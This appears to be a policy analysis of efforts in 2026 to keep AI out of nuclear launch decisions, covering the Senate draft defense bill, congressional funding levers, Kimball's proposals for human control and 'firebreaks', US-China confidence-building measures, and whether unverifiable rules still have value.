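In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense authorization act that would bar the Pentagon from using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also calls for records of the data and logic behind target selection, realistic testing, and a central file of failures and near misses. In the same draft, senators urged the Pentagon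 to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

The committee left out a broader ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, *S. 4656* (2026), which went to the committee on June 2, included one. The committee's version would therefore allow software to propose targets and draft the strike plan, as long as a person decided to launch.

The ban is not yet law. The House passed its own defense bill on July 22. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but its announcement did not mention the nuclear provision. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House released a version the same day and that the two chambers had not settled every difference. Both must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

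A statute would be harder to undo than a Pentagon policy because a later administration would need Congress to change it. An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would write the human oversight requirements of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law. Small Wars Journal points out that this would effectively override President Trump's June order to update the directive. A president might still argue that a limit on how to conduct a nuclear war infringes the powers of the commander in chief, and courts would be reluctant to hear a case about secret systems.

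Funding conditions give Congress more practical leverage. If it put the ban in an appropriations law, officials who knowingly spent money on a forbidden system could face discipline and, in principle, prosecution. Congress could also withhold part of a program's budget until the Pentagon delivered a safety review. Auditors would still need to find the forbidden function, which might be a small feature of a large program with a lawful purpose.

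Congress has used its power over spending to keep weapons on alert as well as to restrain them. For years it has barred the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the alert level of land-based missiles. A president who wanted to lower that level to allow more time for deliberation would first need Congress to lift the ban.

Committees can also demand information. Under the fiscal 2026 defense act, a group of senior Pentagon officials must report to Congress on advanced AI by January 31, 2027, according to LawAI. Legislators could use the report to ask which of the military's plans involve nuclear command. The Senate draft would give the independent testing office a central role. But the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, so it may not have enough staff to do the required tests.

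Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, argues that an American law could also serve as a confidence-building measure toward China. Congress could pass it without waiting for Beijing, which had made nuclear talks conditional on American concessions over Taiwan. Both the law and any repeal would be public. But Chinese officials could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed it, and China has no independent legislature to impose an equivalent check on its own leader.

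### Proposed steps for China, the United States and the P5

Before Trump met Xi in September 2026, Markey and Lieu asked Trump to obtain a Chinese commitment to human control. They wrote that the United States "already requires" this principle, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). That overstates section 1638, which imposes no duty. Their request also added little, since in 2024 Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

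In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) hoped the same meeting would begin turning the 2024 principle into concrete measures. He repeated his warning that a rule covering only launch could miss the most serious risks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) likewise calls for security agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

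Kimball's proposals are the most detailed of 2026. He set them out in his July speech and in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Arranged roughly from the easiest to the hardest, they are:

1. The major nuclear-armed states formally commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement.
2. Their engineers and officers discuss "firebreaks", automatic blocks that stop a command system from taking an escalatory step without human approval.
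3. Military officials report regularly to a standing international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks. Independent auditors check their practices.
4. The states stop relying on prompt retaliation and keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

Technical talks on firebreaks are the most promising of these, because each state could adopt a good design without admitting foreigners to its command centers. Independent audits are much less likely if the auditors are foreign, but a state could instead use cleared domestic auditors and give the expert group a summary.

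Kimball also wants the five NPT nuclear-weapon states to freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. He puts these at fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China (including empty silos), and about 96 for France and the United Kingdom combined. States could check a freeze largely with satellites. The freeze would not directly restrict AI, but it might ease the fear of a first strike that makes automation attractive. China would have to accept a permanent gap with the two larger powers, which it has so far been unwilling to do.

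In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about AI than about traditional arms control. The paper describes a new project to find measures that Beijing could support. The center argues that an agreement could remain useful for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, despite the common objection that AI changes too fast. It adds that commercial developers' testing standards are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a secret military standard.

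The second point would help an annual review, since China and the United States could refer to the same published tests. The first point is weaker, because an agreement that names particular technologies could quickly become outdated if the Department of War meets its 30-day target for deploying new commercial models. Rules about separate sensors or human approval would last longer.

China and the United States could start with measures modeled on the older agreements. The two countries have no equivalent of the 1988 launch agreement, although China and Russia signed one in 2009, and India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005. Guerra supports joint missile notification, and China's Pacific missile test in July 2026 showed why it would be useful. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September could also carry reports of false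 alarms. If those measures worked, the P5 could adopt common forms for launch notices and safety reviews before attempting anything as intrusive as an observed exercise.

### Is an unverifiable rule worthless?

Lin advises states not to rely on mutual promises to give up AI in their nuclear forces. A government that kept such a promise might lose useful capabilities while its rival cheated. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 without inspections, is an example of this risk. The United States had already ended its biological weapons program, but the Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its own. A rule on AI could fail in the same way, particularly between an open society and a closed one.

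Yet even an unverified rule can affect how a government acts if it takes the rule seriously. Procurement officials can write the rule into a contract, so that a supplier must deliver a warning tool with separate satellite and radar displays. Instructors can train officers to treat an AI alarm as unconfirmed until they have checked another source. Testers can cite the rule when they find a violation. After a false alert, investigators can ask who departed from it, which makes it harder to put all the blame on the duty crew. These steps don't require foreign inspectors, but officials must be able to object without being punished.

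Verification matters more if a state would lose by obeying the rule alone. Lin distinguishes between the danger of a rival's AI, which a state can reduce only if the rival cooperates, and the danger of its own badly chosen AI, which it can reduce by itself. A ban on machine launch mainly addresses the second danger. A state that keeps the ban is safer from its own software even if its rival cheats, unless it fears that an attack would leave nobody able to retaliate. Leaders also have their own reasons to comply. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to other people or machines, and notes that in China one man holds the authority to launch.

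The same reasoning supports independent warning sources and annual reviews, which cost money and slow decisions somewhat but protect the state that adopts them. With a long minimum time for deliberation, however, a government with vulnerable missiles could lose them while it waited, so it would want strong evidence that its rival was not preparing to strike first. Limits on missiles and alert levels, which satellites can partly check, may matter more for that rule than any inspection of software.
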